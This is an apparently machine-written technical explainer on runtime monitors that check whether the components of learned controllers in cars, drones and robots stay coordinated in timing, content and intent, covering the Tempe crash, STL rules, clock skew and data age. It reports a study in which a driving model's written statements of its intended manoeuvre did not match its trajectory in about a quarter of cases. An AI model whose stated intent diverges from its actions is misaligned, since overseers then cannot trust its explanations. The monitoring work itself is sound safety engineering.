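# Runtime checks that the components of a learned controller stay coordinated

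## What must stay coordinated in a learned controller

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor measurements into commands for the motors, brakes or valves. In a learned controller, engineers have trained at least one component on data rather than writing all of its rules by hand. A component is any part of the controller with its own inputs and outputs, such as a program that finds pedestrians in camera images or one that chooses a steering angle. Self-driving cars, drones and robot arms may all use such controllers. Each component can pass its own tests while the whole controller fails, because one component acts on old data, relies on an assumption that another has dropped, or departs from the plan. Runtime checks are programs that look for these failures while the machine operates.

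### From sensors to brakes

A self-driving car is travelling along a city street at 45 miles per hour, about 20 metres per second, with a cyclist some way ahead. In each cycle of its controller, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) deliver time-stamped images and distance readings. A detector turns the readings from one moment into a list of objects, with a class and a position for each. A tracker links these lists over time. It matches the cyclist in the current list to the cyclist in the previous one, and attaches a velocity and a history of positions. A predictor uses the tracks to compute the paths that each object may follow over the next few seconds. The planner uses those paths, the map and the route to produce a trajectory for the car, and a final program converts the trajectory into commands for the actuators, the devices that steer, accelerate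 and brake.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, treat such a car as one instance of a general loop of sensing, planning and acting. *EvoEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring self-driving cars, divides driving systems into similar modules, and its monitor reads the messages that pass between them. Not every car has such messages. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, describe a shift in industry from separate components towards large end-to-end models, which turn video into a trajectory. These models may have no boundaries between detector, tracker and predictor, so a monitor has to work with what remains visible: the inputs, the time stamps, the trajectory and, in some models, a written statement of what the car is about to do.

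A monitor is a program that reads the trace, the time-stamped record of a running system's signals, and reports whether a stated relation holds. For the car above, engineers might require that the planner never use a track whose underlying measurement is more than 0.2 seconds old, since the car covers 4 metres in that time. The monitor would then compare two time stamps on every cycle and raise an alarm when they differed by more than 0.2 seconds. A stricter relation usually means fewer missed failures (failures that raise no alarm) but more false alarms (alarms raised when nothing has failed). False alarms can be dangerous too, because a car that brakes hard without need may cause a collision.

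### Timing, content and intent

The components of a learned controller are coordinated when they use data of compatible age, store or output compatible values for facts about the world such as an object's position, and follow the same plan. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

In May 2021, a timing fault disrupted the sixth flight of NASA's Ingenuity helicopter on Mars. Ingenuity estimated its motion by adding up measured accelerations and rotation rates, and its control system used the estimate 500 times a second. Such estimates drift, so a downward-looking camera took 30 pictures a second to correct them. The navigation algorithm used each picture's time stamp to predict where known surface features should appear at that moment, then corrected the estimate by the difference between prediction and picture. About 54 seconds into the flight, according to NASA's *Surviving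 an In-Flight Anomaly*, a glitch lost one image and left every later image with an inaccurate time stamp. The camera and the algorithm both kept working, but the algorithm now compared each picture with a prediction for the wrong moment and corrected errors that did not exist. The helicopter rolled and pitched by more than 20 degrees. It still landed within about 5 metres of the intended spot, partly because its designers had left a wide stability margin and partly because the software ignored camera images in the last phase of descent. NASA's account mentions no trained component, so the case illustrates only the timing fault, but a trained navigation program given the same false time stamps would start from the same bad information.

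Coordination of content fails when two components represent the same thing in incompatible ways. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, for example, one part of the car's software tracked a moving object for more than five seconds while another part repeatedly treated it as stationary.

Components can be coordinated and still share a wrong belief. In December 2023 two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix struck the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. Waymo (2024) attributed the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, which it traced to the persistent mismatch in orientation between the two trucks. Neither that account nor *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (NHTSA, 2024), Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, indicates that the cars' components disagreed. If the planner simply followed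 a bad prediction, the components were coordinated, and a coordination monitor would not have raised an alarm.

Intent fails when the actions do not carry out the current plan. Yu and colleagues studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA that writes a short statement of the intended manoeuvre and the reason for it, and outputs a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. They ran the model in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, collected 150 pairs of statement and trajectory, and judged the pairs by hand. A third of the statements were unreliable, mostly because they cited something that the camera images did not support. For 26 of the 100 reliable statements, the trajectory did not match the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The numbers are small, and the researchers chose scenes for variety, so 26%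 is the rate on their benchmark, not in ordinary driving. The two unsafe trajectories that matched their statements show that a car can carry out its plan and still be dangerous.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel to oversee it. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

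| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Path predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
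| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The way the system predicted paths explains the pattern. It used an object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, and a goal typical of the object's class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of travelling along that lane. An object classed as "other" was given no goal and treated as static. Whenever the perception software changed an object's class, the prediction software stopped using the object's history, so each change made the pedestrian a new object. When a class lasted for a few tenths of a second, some history accumulated, but the software combined it with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the road, while she was walking across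 it. The system never classed her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around an object it had classified as static. At 1.2 seconds that plan was no longer possible, and a feature named action suppression held back braking for one second while the system verified the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared false alarms and the violent manoeuvres they would cause. When the second ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually. The operator, who had been looking down towards where she kept her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

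A monitor could have checked that the predicted path was compatible with the object's recently tracked positions, whatever class the system currently assigned to the object. The check would fail if the system predicted that the object was static when the past second's detections showed it moving, or predicted a path along the road when they showed it moving across. The monitor would have needed to match detections to one object without relying on the class. It would then have had several chances to raise an alarm as the class changed between 4.2 and 2.7 seconds before impact.

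The car also had room to stop. At 3.9 seconds it was about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. By simple arithmetic, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop from that speed within the system's own limits on braking force and how quickly that force may build up.

The report does not show, however, that such a monitor would have prevented the crash. An alarm helps only if something acts on it, and the operator was looking away. The designers had already chosen to delay braking because they feared false alarms, and a rule this strict might have produced many of them. The closest evidence is a simulation by Uber, in which a later version of the software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But that version also kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing mid-block and no longer suppressed braking,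 so the simulation tested a repaired system rather than a monitor. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

### Why trained components are harder to check than gears

Two meshed gears also have to stay coordinated. If a gear with 20 teeth drives one with 40, the larger gear always turns at half the speed of the smaller because the meshed teeth enforce that ratio. Wear loosens the fit slowly, so a mechanic can measure the play between the teeth at intervals and replace the gears before they fail.

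The relation between a trained detector and a trained predictor is statistical rather than fixed. The detector gives the right class at some rate and the right position within some error, and the predictor works well so long as those errors resemble the ones in its training data. The relation also depends on the input. A detector may classify thousands of cars consistently and then switch between classes for a person with a bicycle. Rueß and Burton note that neural networks are usually not robust on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and that even a small change of input can have uncertain effects. Older safety engineering modelled how each part breaks and how the fault spreads. In a system that is complex in Rueß and Burton's sense, the parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the parts alone, so a catalogue of broken parts is incomplete.

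A learned controller can also change across a whole fleet much faster than a gearbox could. Waymo replaced the software behind the tow-truck collisions in all 444 affected cars within about three and a half weeks. But an update may not have the intended effect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the whole fleet, but most of the incidents came after the update, and the regulator later opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The NTSB is investigating similar incidents in Austin and has yet to determine a probable cause, so it is too early to call them failures of coordination. They still show why engineers who measured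 a relation on one version need to measure it again on the next, including whenever they retrain a component.

### Fast-slow controllers and action chunks

A fast-slow controller pairs a large model that runs at a low rate with a small one that reads its output and acts at a high rate. The work is split because a model large enough to interpret a whole scene may need a good fraction of a second for each output, while a robot's joints need new commands far more often. If the slow model produces 5 outputs a second and the fast one 100, the fast model uses each slow output 20 times. By the last use, the slow output is based on observations that are almost 0.2 seconds old, plus the time the slow model took to compute it. If someone moves a cup in the meantime, the fast model may receive a fresh image of the cup in one place and an instruction to reach for it in another. Ingenuity also ran at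 two rates, with about 17 control cycles for each picture, but it had no large model.

An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions that a policy outputs in one inference. The policy is the component that chooses actions, and an inference is one run of the model. With 16 actions in a chunk and 20 actions a second, one inference covers 0.8 seconds of movement. The machine doesn't have to wait for the model before every action, but the last action in the chunk is based on an observation that is at least three quarters of a second old. Many controllers therefore execute only the first part of a chunk before they compute a new one. The old and new chunks then each propose an action for the same moment, and a monitor can compare the two. Yu and colleagues cite a recent failure detector for robot manipulation that scores inconsistency between consecutive chunks. A difference between chunks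 is not in itself a fault, since a new observation may justify a new plan.

### Runtime checks, tests and proofs

A proof before deployment aims to cover every possible run of the machine. Rueß and Burton outline such a proof for an automatic emergency brake. Let S be the set of known safe states of the car and its surroundings, and EB(S) the set of states that emergency braking can lead to from there. The task is to show that EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that braking from a safe state always ends in a safe state. The difficulty lies in specifying which states of an open street belong to S and in modeling a perception system whose errors depend on its input.

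Testing requires less. It examines only the runs that somebody has tried, and testers must infer how the controller behaves in the others. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, which suggests how much driving can precede a fatal combination of circumstances.

A runtime monitor examines only the run in progress. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) presents this as an advantage because it avoids exhaustive offline analysis. Engineers could have written the Tempe relation between positions and path, for instance, without foreseeing pedestrians or bicycles, because it mentions neither. However, the monitor detects a broken relation only once the trace shows it, perhaps with a second or two left to act, and it doesn't check relations nobody wrote down. Writing them down can be hard. The same paper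 notes that learned systems operate on internal representations, while engineers normally state requirements in terms of positions and speeds, and it warns that an extra perception module to translate between the two may add errors.

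## Writing the required relations as rules a monitor can evaluate

A monitor needs a rule that it can evaluate from signals in the trace. "The planner and the predictor should agree" is too vague to evaluate because it leaves out the signals, the permitted difference and the time limit. To turn such a requirement into a rule, engineers can list every interface between components, write down what each side assumes and guarantees there, choose signals that would reveal a breach, and record those signals.

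### From interfaces to signals

An interface is any point where one component's output becomes another's input. The table below applies the first three steps to a self-driving car with separate components. The limits shown are illustrative.

| Interface | What one side assumes | What the other side guarantees | Signals that reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector to tracker | All objects in a list come from one moment | The detector stamps each list with the time of its measurement | Measurement times, object positions |
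| Tracker to predictor | A track describes one object throughout | The tracker keeps the track's number when the object's class changes | Track numbers, classes, positions |
| Predictor to planner | Objects stay near their predicted paths for the next second | The predictor's error after one second stays below 1 metre | Predicted positions, positions measured a second later |
| Planner to actuator program | The program adopts a new driving mode within 100 milliseconds | The program switches and confirms the switch | Mode on each side, times of the changes |

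Engineers can find one kind of fault, an assumption with no matching guarantee, before they write any monitor. The Tempe car's prediction software dropped an object's history whenever the object's class changed. Anyone filling in the third row for that car would have had to ask whether the predictor could stay within its limit just after such a change.

The third row also shows why the choice of signals matters. Nobody can judge a prediction at the moment the predictor makes it, but one second later the detector measures where the object really is. The monitor can store the prediction and compare the two positions then. If the predictor treats a person as static and the person walks at 1.4 metres a second, the error after one second is 1.4 metres, which exceeds the limit in the table. (Engineers should take the real limit from data on how much healthy components disagree.)

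For each value, the trace needs the time of the underlying measurement, the time the component sent the value, the name of the clock that supplied each time stamp, and a number that links the output to the input that produced it. Engineers should keep the values as well as the monitor's verdicts so they can run a corrected rule on old recordings.

### Contracts and runtime guards

A contract states that a component guarantees property P as long as assumption A holds. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, use contracts to break a proof about a whole vehicle into proofs about its parts. If part M₁ guarantees P whenever A holds, and part M₂ guarantees A, then the two together guarantee P, which can be proved without analysing all their joint states. Often the components depend on each other, since a planner relies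 on the detector while the car's movements determine the detector's input. The proof then needs an inductive argument, for example that contracts which have held up to one moment also hold at the next.

One example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. M₁ consists of the vehicle and its braking system, and M₂ is a neural network that labels camera images. The contract for M₁ requires the speed to reach zero within three seconds whenever the label is "red". A monitor can check this directly because the label and the speed are both in the trace. The contract for M₂ is harder to check because it concerns the actual colour of the light, and the only signal about that colour is the network's own output.

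Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replace the colour with a condition on the network's input. Their method groups training inputs that share a known label into clusters, and treats each cluster as a region with a centre c and a radius r. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives every input in the region the same label as the centre:

|x − c| < r ⇒ Label(x) = Label(c)

The proof does not cover inputs outside the proven regions, so a runtime guard checks whether each input lies inside one. While the car drives, the guard measures the distance from the current input to the regions' centres and calls for a fail-safe action if the input lies outside every region. It does not need the correct label to do this. However, the proof shows only that the network is consistent across a region. The hypothesis that the label is also correct everywhere in the region rests on the known labels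 of the training inputs there.

The same researchers had applied the region analysis to a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose neural networks use five inputs, such as the distance and angle of an intruding aircraft, to choose among five advisories. They proved 177 regions safe, 52 of them only against particular wrong advisories. One region is centred at (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) in normalised units and has a radius of 0.28, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. An input of (0.25, 0.31, 0.20, 0.33, 0.40) lies 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.21 from the centre, so the guard would let it pass and the network is certain to advise "clear of conflict". If the first number were 0.35, the input would lie 0.31 from the centre and this region's proof would no longer apply.

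Păsăreanu and colleagues propose such guards but do not build or measure them. The guards may be impractical for camera images. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, so small regions around the training images could exclude most street scenes, and the guard would then raise alarms almost constantly. Guards that check simpler assumptions, such as a limit on the age of distance readings, look more promising.

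### Signal Temporal Logic and the robustness value

Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, is a notation for rules about values that change over time. An STL rule applies operators such as "always" and "eventually within 100 milliseconds" to a comparison such as "the difference is less than 0.7". A program can evaluate the rule because it specifies exactly which moments it covers.

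The program can also compute a robustness value, the margin by which the trace satisfies or breaks the rule. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) builds this value from the smallest parts of the rule. Each comparison has a margin at each moment, positive when the comparison holds and negative when it fails. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

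Take the rule that two signals always differ by less than 0.7, and suppose that the monitor reads differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The margins are:

- 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5
- 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2
- 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2

The smallest margin is −0.2, so the signals break the rule by 0.2. If the rule required only that the signals come within 0.7 of each other at least once in those three readings, its value would be the largest margin, 0.5, and it would hold.

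A robustness value is easy to misread. An "always" rule takes its value from the worst reading, however good the others are. A rule that joins a distance in metres and an angle in radians with "and" takes the smaller number, so engineers have to scale the two first to make them comparable. Definitions also differ on whether a value of exactly zero counts as a pass.

The rule about driving modes in the table needs both operators. Let c be true at the moment the planner changes mode, and f be true when the actuator program adopts the new mode. The rule is then:

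always (c → eventually within 100 ms f)

After every mode change, the monitor checks for the response f within the next 100 milliseconds. It can report success as soon as f occurs, but a breach only after the 100 milliseconds have passed. Rules about the future therefore suit recorded traces better than running machines. For use during operation, engineers can rewrite a time-limited rule to refer only to the past. At each moment, the monitor then checks whether a mode change that happened 100 milliseconds ago has been followed by f.

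### When the components keep different clocks

The planner and the actuator program may run on separate computers, each with its own clock. Suppose the planner's clock timestamps the mode change, the program's clock timestamps the response, and the timestamps differ by 80 milliseconds. The rule would hold with 20 milliseconds to spare if both timestamps came from the same clock, but here part of the difference may be clock skew.

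If the skew is at most 15 milliseconds, the true delay is between 65 and 95 milliseconds and the rule holds. If the skew can reach 30 milliseconds, the true delay is between 50 and 110 milliseconds. The response may then have been on time or late, so the correct verdict is "inconclusive".

This calculation assumes that the offset between the clocks stays constant from the mode change to the response. Over a tenth of a second that is usually reasonable, since an ordinary quartz clock gains or loses only a few microseconds in that time. The assumption fails if the synchronisation software makes a clock jump between the two events. Formal work on clock skew usually allows for changes in the offset. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) uses a model in which each event may have happened up to the full skew before or after its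 time stamp, so a delay measured between two clocks may be wrong by twice the skew. A skew of 15 milliseconds would then be enough to give a range of 50 to 110 milliseconds and an inconclusive verdict. Engineers who use a published monitor need to know which assumption it makes.

Messages can settle some of these cases. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (Tekken Valapil, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues, 2017) describes two processes that must never use a shared resource at the same time. The first records that it used the resource from time 45 to 50, and the second from 55 to 60. If the clocks can differ by more than 5 units, the two periods may have overlapped. But they cannot have overlapped if the first process sent a message at 51, after it had finished, and the second received it at 54, before it started. A message cannot arrive before it is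 sent, so this holds however much the clocks differ. A trace should therefore include when each message was sent and received.

A message shows the order of two events but not the time between them. To check the mode-change rule, the program could send the planner a confirmation as soon as it switches, and the planner could time the whole exchange on its own clock. If the confirmation arrives 92 milliseconds after the mode change, the program must have switched within 92 milliseconds, regardless of the skew between their clocks.

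### Exact and approximate monitors

When a rule involves many events on several clocks, a monitor cannot check it just by subtracting one timestamp from another. An exact monitor checks the rule under every clock alignment that the known skew permits. It reports that the rule holds if it holds under all of them, that it fails if it fails under all of them, and otherwise that the trace is inconclusive.

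Tekken Valapil and colleagues use an SMT solver for this search, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The constraints describe the recorded events, the messages and the permitted skew, and another formula describes the breach. The solver either finds an alignment that contains the breach or shows that none exists, but it may take a very long time. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no monitor for arbitrary rules can always be right, leave the system undisturbed and finish in a time that grows only polynomially with the trace. Many rules are much easier to check than this worst case.

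Bonakdarpour and colleagues avoid most of the search by keeping less information. Suppose a signal switches on at time 3 and off at time 6, and the skew is at most 2. The signal actually switched on between 1 and 5, and off between 4 and 8. The approximate monitor divides time at 1, 4, 5 and 8, and lists what the signal may have done in each interval. Between 4 and 5, it may have stayed on, switched on, switched off, or switched on and then off. The monitor then combines the lists for all signals according to the rule.

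The shortcut monitor treats the pieces separately, so it may count a single switch in two of them and include histories that could never have happened. The true history is always on its list, so when every history on the list leads to the same verdict, that verdict is correct. However, the shortcut monitor returns more inconclusive verdicts than the exact monitor.

On randomly generated traces, the approximate monitor took less than 1.4 milliseconds on average in every configuration. It was between 2,320 and 397,000 times faster than the exact monitor wherever the exact monitor finished within its time limit. These ratios overstate the approximate monitor's advantage, because the researchers had adapted the exact monitor to a different kind of signal, which made it slower than its original version.

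The loss of precision depended heavily on the rule. For rules without time limits it was often small, but mainly because the first or last values of many random traces decided the verdict at once. On the remaining traces, the approximate monitor gave no verdict in about half of the cases that the exact monitor decided. It did worse on rules of the form "every p is followed by q within a time limit", such as the mode-change rule. When such a rule held, the approximate monitor confirmed it in all but 7% or 12% of cases, depending on the limit. When the rule was broken, it failed to report the violation in 69% or 75% of the cases that the exact monitor decided. An engineer who ignored inconclusive verdicts would therefore miss most of the late responses.

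One remedy is to run the approximate monitor first and the exact one only when the first verdict is inconclusive. This combination always returns the exact verdict, but it reduced the estimated total running time by only 21%, because the exact monitor spent most of its time on the third of traces that were inconclusive.

The exact monitor is hard to use on a moving machine. It took between 3 and 322 seconds to check whether a few simulated drones kept apart during one second of flight, and it timed out in two configurations with four drones. A specialised version of the approximate monitor took less than 16 milliseconds. For rules about the past, Bonakdarpour and colleagues also built a version that processes data as they arrive, in less than 2 milliseconds per portion on average. Its verdicts lag behind the newest data by the maximum skew, because events from that period may still arrive.

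### Monitoring without a global clock

*Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (Koll and Abbas, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds every moment at which a formula could have held. The earlier exact monitor gave a verdict only for the start of the trace. A moment here is a set of clock readings, one for each component, that may have been simultaneous. If engineers write a formula that describes a breach of a required relation, the algorithm returns every moment at which that breach was possible. After an incident, they can use these moments to find the places to examine in a long recording.

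The method treats each component's clock as one axis of a space, where the readings that may have been simultaneous form a band around the diagonal. A comparison such as "signal 1 is at least 0" selects the parts of the band where it is true. "And" keeps the overlap of two such regions, "or" joins them, and "eventually within" shifts a region back in time. "Until", which requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another becomes true, is harder because the algorithm has to find a path through the region where the first condition holds, with every clock moving forward along it. To find this path, the algorithm approximates the regions with boxes.

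The algorithm covers a part of STL that Koll and Abbas call DiSTL. It includes "always", "eventually" and "until", but engineers may join two temporal conditions only with "or", not with "and", and may apply "always" only to conditions without temporal operators. These restrictions are needed because two conditions might each hold under some alignment of the clocks while no single alignment satisfies both. To rule this out, the algorithm would have to track all the alignments, which quickly becomes impractical.

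A breach of the mode-change rule fits within these limits:

eventually (c and always within 100 ms not f)

In the example with 30 milliseconds of skew, the algorithm would return the moments at which the response may have been late.

DiSTL cannot directly express the rule that two signals differ by less than 0.7, because each of its comparisons is between one component's signal and a constant. A component that receives both signals could compute their difference and publish it as a new signal. But it would compare the values as they arrived, and those may come from different times.

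Koll and Abbas tested a simplified implementation on 6-second synthetic signals with a skew setting of 50 milliseconds. The implementation processed them in less than 6 seconds for up to 57 components when the rule had no temporal operators, but for only 6 or 9 components with the two temporal rules. That would be enough for the car in the table. The simplification can add moments when the breach was impossible, but it doesn't leave out any moments when it was possible. The algorithm needs the complete recording before it starts, so it cannot yet raise an alarm while the machine is moving.

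### Rules over learned vectors

Some interfaces carry a vector, a list of perhaps hundreds of numbers, in which no single entry stands for a position or a speed. The large model in a fast-slow controller may pass such a vector to the small one. Engineers cannot set a meaningful limit, such as 0.7, on any of its entries.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* replaces the basic comparison in a rule with a test of distance. Engineers supply reference images of a situation, such as an empty robot gripper. An encoder, a trained network that turns images into vectors called embeddings, converts the references and the current camera image. A basic statement is true when the current vector lies within a given distance of the nearest reference vector. Embedding temporal logic (ETL) combines these statements into rules using "always", "eventually"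 and "until". It has no operator for "within 100 milliseconds", so engineers have to set a deadline through the length of the window that the monitor reads.

In the paper's example, the rule is that the gripper always looks empty, and the permitted distance is 0.409. Over four frames the measured distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the margin below the permitted distance shrinks from 0.082 to 0.035, then 0.006, then about −0.02. In the fourth frame the gripper has grasped the object, and the monitor reports that the rule no longer holds.

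The researchers first tested ETL on a simulated car whose true position they knew in every frame. When the rule was to reach a goal, the monitor was correct about whether the car was at the goal in 98.6% of frames. It detected 83% of the frames in which the car was at the goal, and 87% of its detections were correct. These three figures imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that never detected anything would have been correct about 95% of the time. For a zone that the car had to avoid, about three in ten detections were false. The monitor identified the order of two goals correctly in every test run.

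The researchers tested ETL on simulated robot arms and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and is 1 when both are perfect. ETL averaged 0.82 over three tasks, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for two other methods that use vectors. It scored 0.90 when the robot stacked blocks but only 0.59 when it sorted them by colour. On five recordings of real robots, it averaged 0.81 and found the right order of steps in four. A vision-language model scored 0.39 on the same recordings, but it was a small model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current ones. The researchers determined the correct answers for these recordings from the measured opening of the gripper. A machine with such a sensor can use an ordinary STL rule for grasping, which is easier to read and check.

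A distance adds up all the differences between two vectors without showing which ones matter. A change in lighting may move the vector a long way even though the task is going well, while a gripper just beside a cup may give almost the same vector as one holding it. In the one real recording where ETL got the order wrong, the steps lay close together in the encoder's space. Many encoders also learn from single images, so their vectors do not show whether an object is moving towards the gripper or away from it. A permitted distance is meaningful only for the encoder and distance measure it was set for.

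The last point limits what ETL can do for coordination. ETL compares observations with reference images, whereas a coordination check must compare components with each other. Two separately trained networks may represent the same cup by vectors that point in different directions. Rotating all of one network's vectors would preserve the distances among them but change their distances to the other network's vectors, so a large distance between the two networks' vectors does not mean that the networks disagree. Engineers could instead give each component its own references for "the gripper holds the cup" and require the statement to be true for both components at the same times. The ETL experiments did not test this.

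Hoxha and colleagues instead train an encoder to output quantities that people can read. From camera images, it predicts the margins of a fixed list of statements, such as "the car has kept its distance from the pedestrian throughout the last K steps". The monitor can compute the value of any rule that joins these statements with "and" and "or", without further training. It computes "and" as a minimum and "or" as a maximum, and neither can increase the largest error. If every predicted margin is off by at most 0.2, the value of the whole rule is also off by at most 0.2, so a predicted value of 0.3 would guarantee a true value of at least 0.1. In practice, the guarantee is statistical and comes from a calibration set. It held in tests on recorded Waymo drives.

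A second, simpler encoder predicts only the current margins, and the monitor assembles the history. On a simulated pedestrian crossing, the simpler encoder gave tighter guarantees for rules about short periods, but the first encoder's guarantees were up to four times tighter for rules about long periods. Both encoders need training data that pair each image with the true distances and speeds. Engineers may not have comparable data for every vector that passes between components.

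## Checking that each component works on data of the right age

Data age is the time between a measurement and the moment a component uses data derived from it. Checking a limit on data age requires only two clock readings. The check also works at interfaces that carry learned vectors, because a vector can have a time stamp even when nobody can interpret its entries.

### From the measurement to the point of use

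The check has four steps:

1. The sensor's driver stamps each measurement with the time of the measurement.
2. Every component copies the stamp from its input to its output.
3. The component that uses the data subtracts the stamp from the current time.
4. The monitor compares the result with a limit and raises an alarm if the data is older.

Suppose a car's camera takes an image at 10.000 seconds. The detector is busy and finishes processing the image at 10.140. The tracker sends its tracks at 10.160, they arrive at the planner at 10.165, and the planner reads them at 10.230. The data is then 230 milliseconds old, which is over a limit of 200 milliseconds. If the planner measured the age from when the tracks arrived, it would get 65 milliseconds and raise no alarm. The error is largest when the detector is slow, which is also when the data is most likely to be too old.

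Checks based on arrival times need no cooperation from the other components. The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of programs for passing messages between robot components, has an option that uses the current time when a message has no timestamp. The documentation for its *message_filters package* advises against this option because "the delays are unpredictable".

Copying the stamp takes care when an output combines several measurements. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how cars from the company Zoox collect one second of radar returns into a single set and stamp it with the time of the newest return. The oldest return may be a full second older than that stamp, so the cars also keep a time for each point. Similarly, a tracker can extrapolate an object's position for several cycles without a new detection,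 so the track's age should be counted from the last real detection.

A component can also run on schedule with old data. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes a configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which a timer starts the control program every 30 milliseconds. Some of Autoware's programs read data from internal queues, and the arrival of new data in a queue does not start the program. A monitor that checks only whether each program meets its deadline would therefore miss an old message in a queue.

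Standard tracing tools may also miss outdated data. TIER IV's *TILDE, a framework tools to detect deadline overrun* explains that CARET, which follows messages through ROS, cannot observe what a component does with a message after receiving it. TILDE adds tracking inside the application. According to Yano and Azumi, it records the freshness of each message and detects missed deadlines during operation. TIER IV still labels it as under development.

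### Ages across two clocks

An age computed from two computers' clocks includes any clock skew between them. Han, Wang and Liwang (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception*, face this problem with cars that share what their sensors detect. One car sends a message at t₁ on its own clock, and the other receives it at t₂ on its clock. The second car sends a message back at t₃, which arrives at t₄ on the first car's clock. If both messages take equally long, the second clock is ahead of the first by

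θ = ((t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)) / 2

With t₁ = 0, t₂ = 25, t₃ = 30 and t₄ = 25 milliseconds, the offset is (25 + 5) / 2 = 15 milliseconds. The first car can then subtract 15 milliseconds from the other car's stamps before it computes an age. If one message took 12 milliseconds longer than the other, the estimate would be wrong by half of that, or 6 milliseconds. Delays between moving cars are rarely equal, so Han and colleagues combine many exchanges and keep an estimate of the remaining uncertainty. (The earlier rules for clock skew apply to that remainder.)

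Han and colleagues also estimate how old data will be on delivery. Data may be 40 milliseconds old when a car selects it for sending, but 100 milliseconds old by the time another car can use it. They add that fresh data may still be inaccurate or repeat what the receiving car already measured.

### The 1981 Space Shuttle delay

Arrival times are still useful for checking whether data arrives on schedule. Such a check stopped the first attempt to launch the Space Shuttle, on 10 April 1981. Garman, a manager in NASA's software division, describes the incident in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981). The Shuttle's software had no trained components, but the same fault could just as easily occur in a controller that did.

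Four of the Shuttle's five computers ran identical primary software. The fifth ran backup software from a different company, in case a programming error disabled the other four at once. The backup read the sensor data that the primary computers fetched, so that it would be ready to take over. To avoid contamination by a faulty primary computer, it stopped reading any data line on which a fetch appeared at an unexpected time.

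The fault began about 30 hours before the planned launch, when engineers switched on the first primary computer. Its software needed the current time to calculate when to start its repeating processes, so that they would run in step with the telemetry, the stream of measurements sent to the ground. The primary computers did not normally read their clocks directly, because the four clocks would give slightly different answers. Instead, they took the time from the next entry in a queue of scheduled start times, which was identical on all four computers and always close to the present. The queue should have been empty when the first computer started, in which case the software would have used the clock.

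About two years earlier, however, programmers had added a routine that put a delay into the queue just before this calculation. As a result, the software used a time slightly in the future as the current time. This caused no problems until about a year before the flight, when programmers lengthened the delay to fix an unrelated overload. The longer delay created a 1-in-67 chance that the calculated start time would appear to be in the past. In that case, the operating system made the start time one cycle later, and almost every process ran one cycle late.

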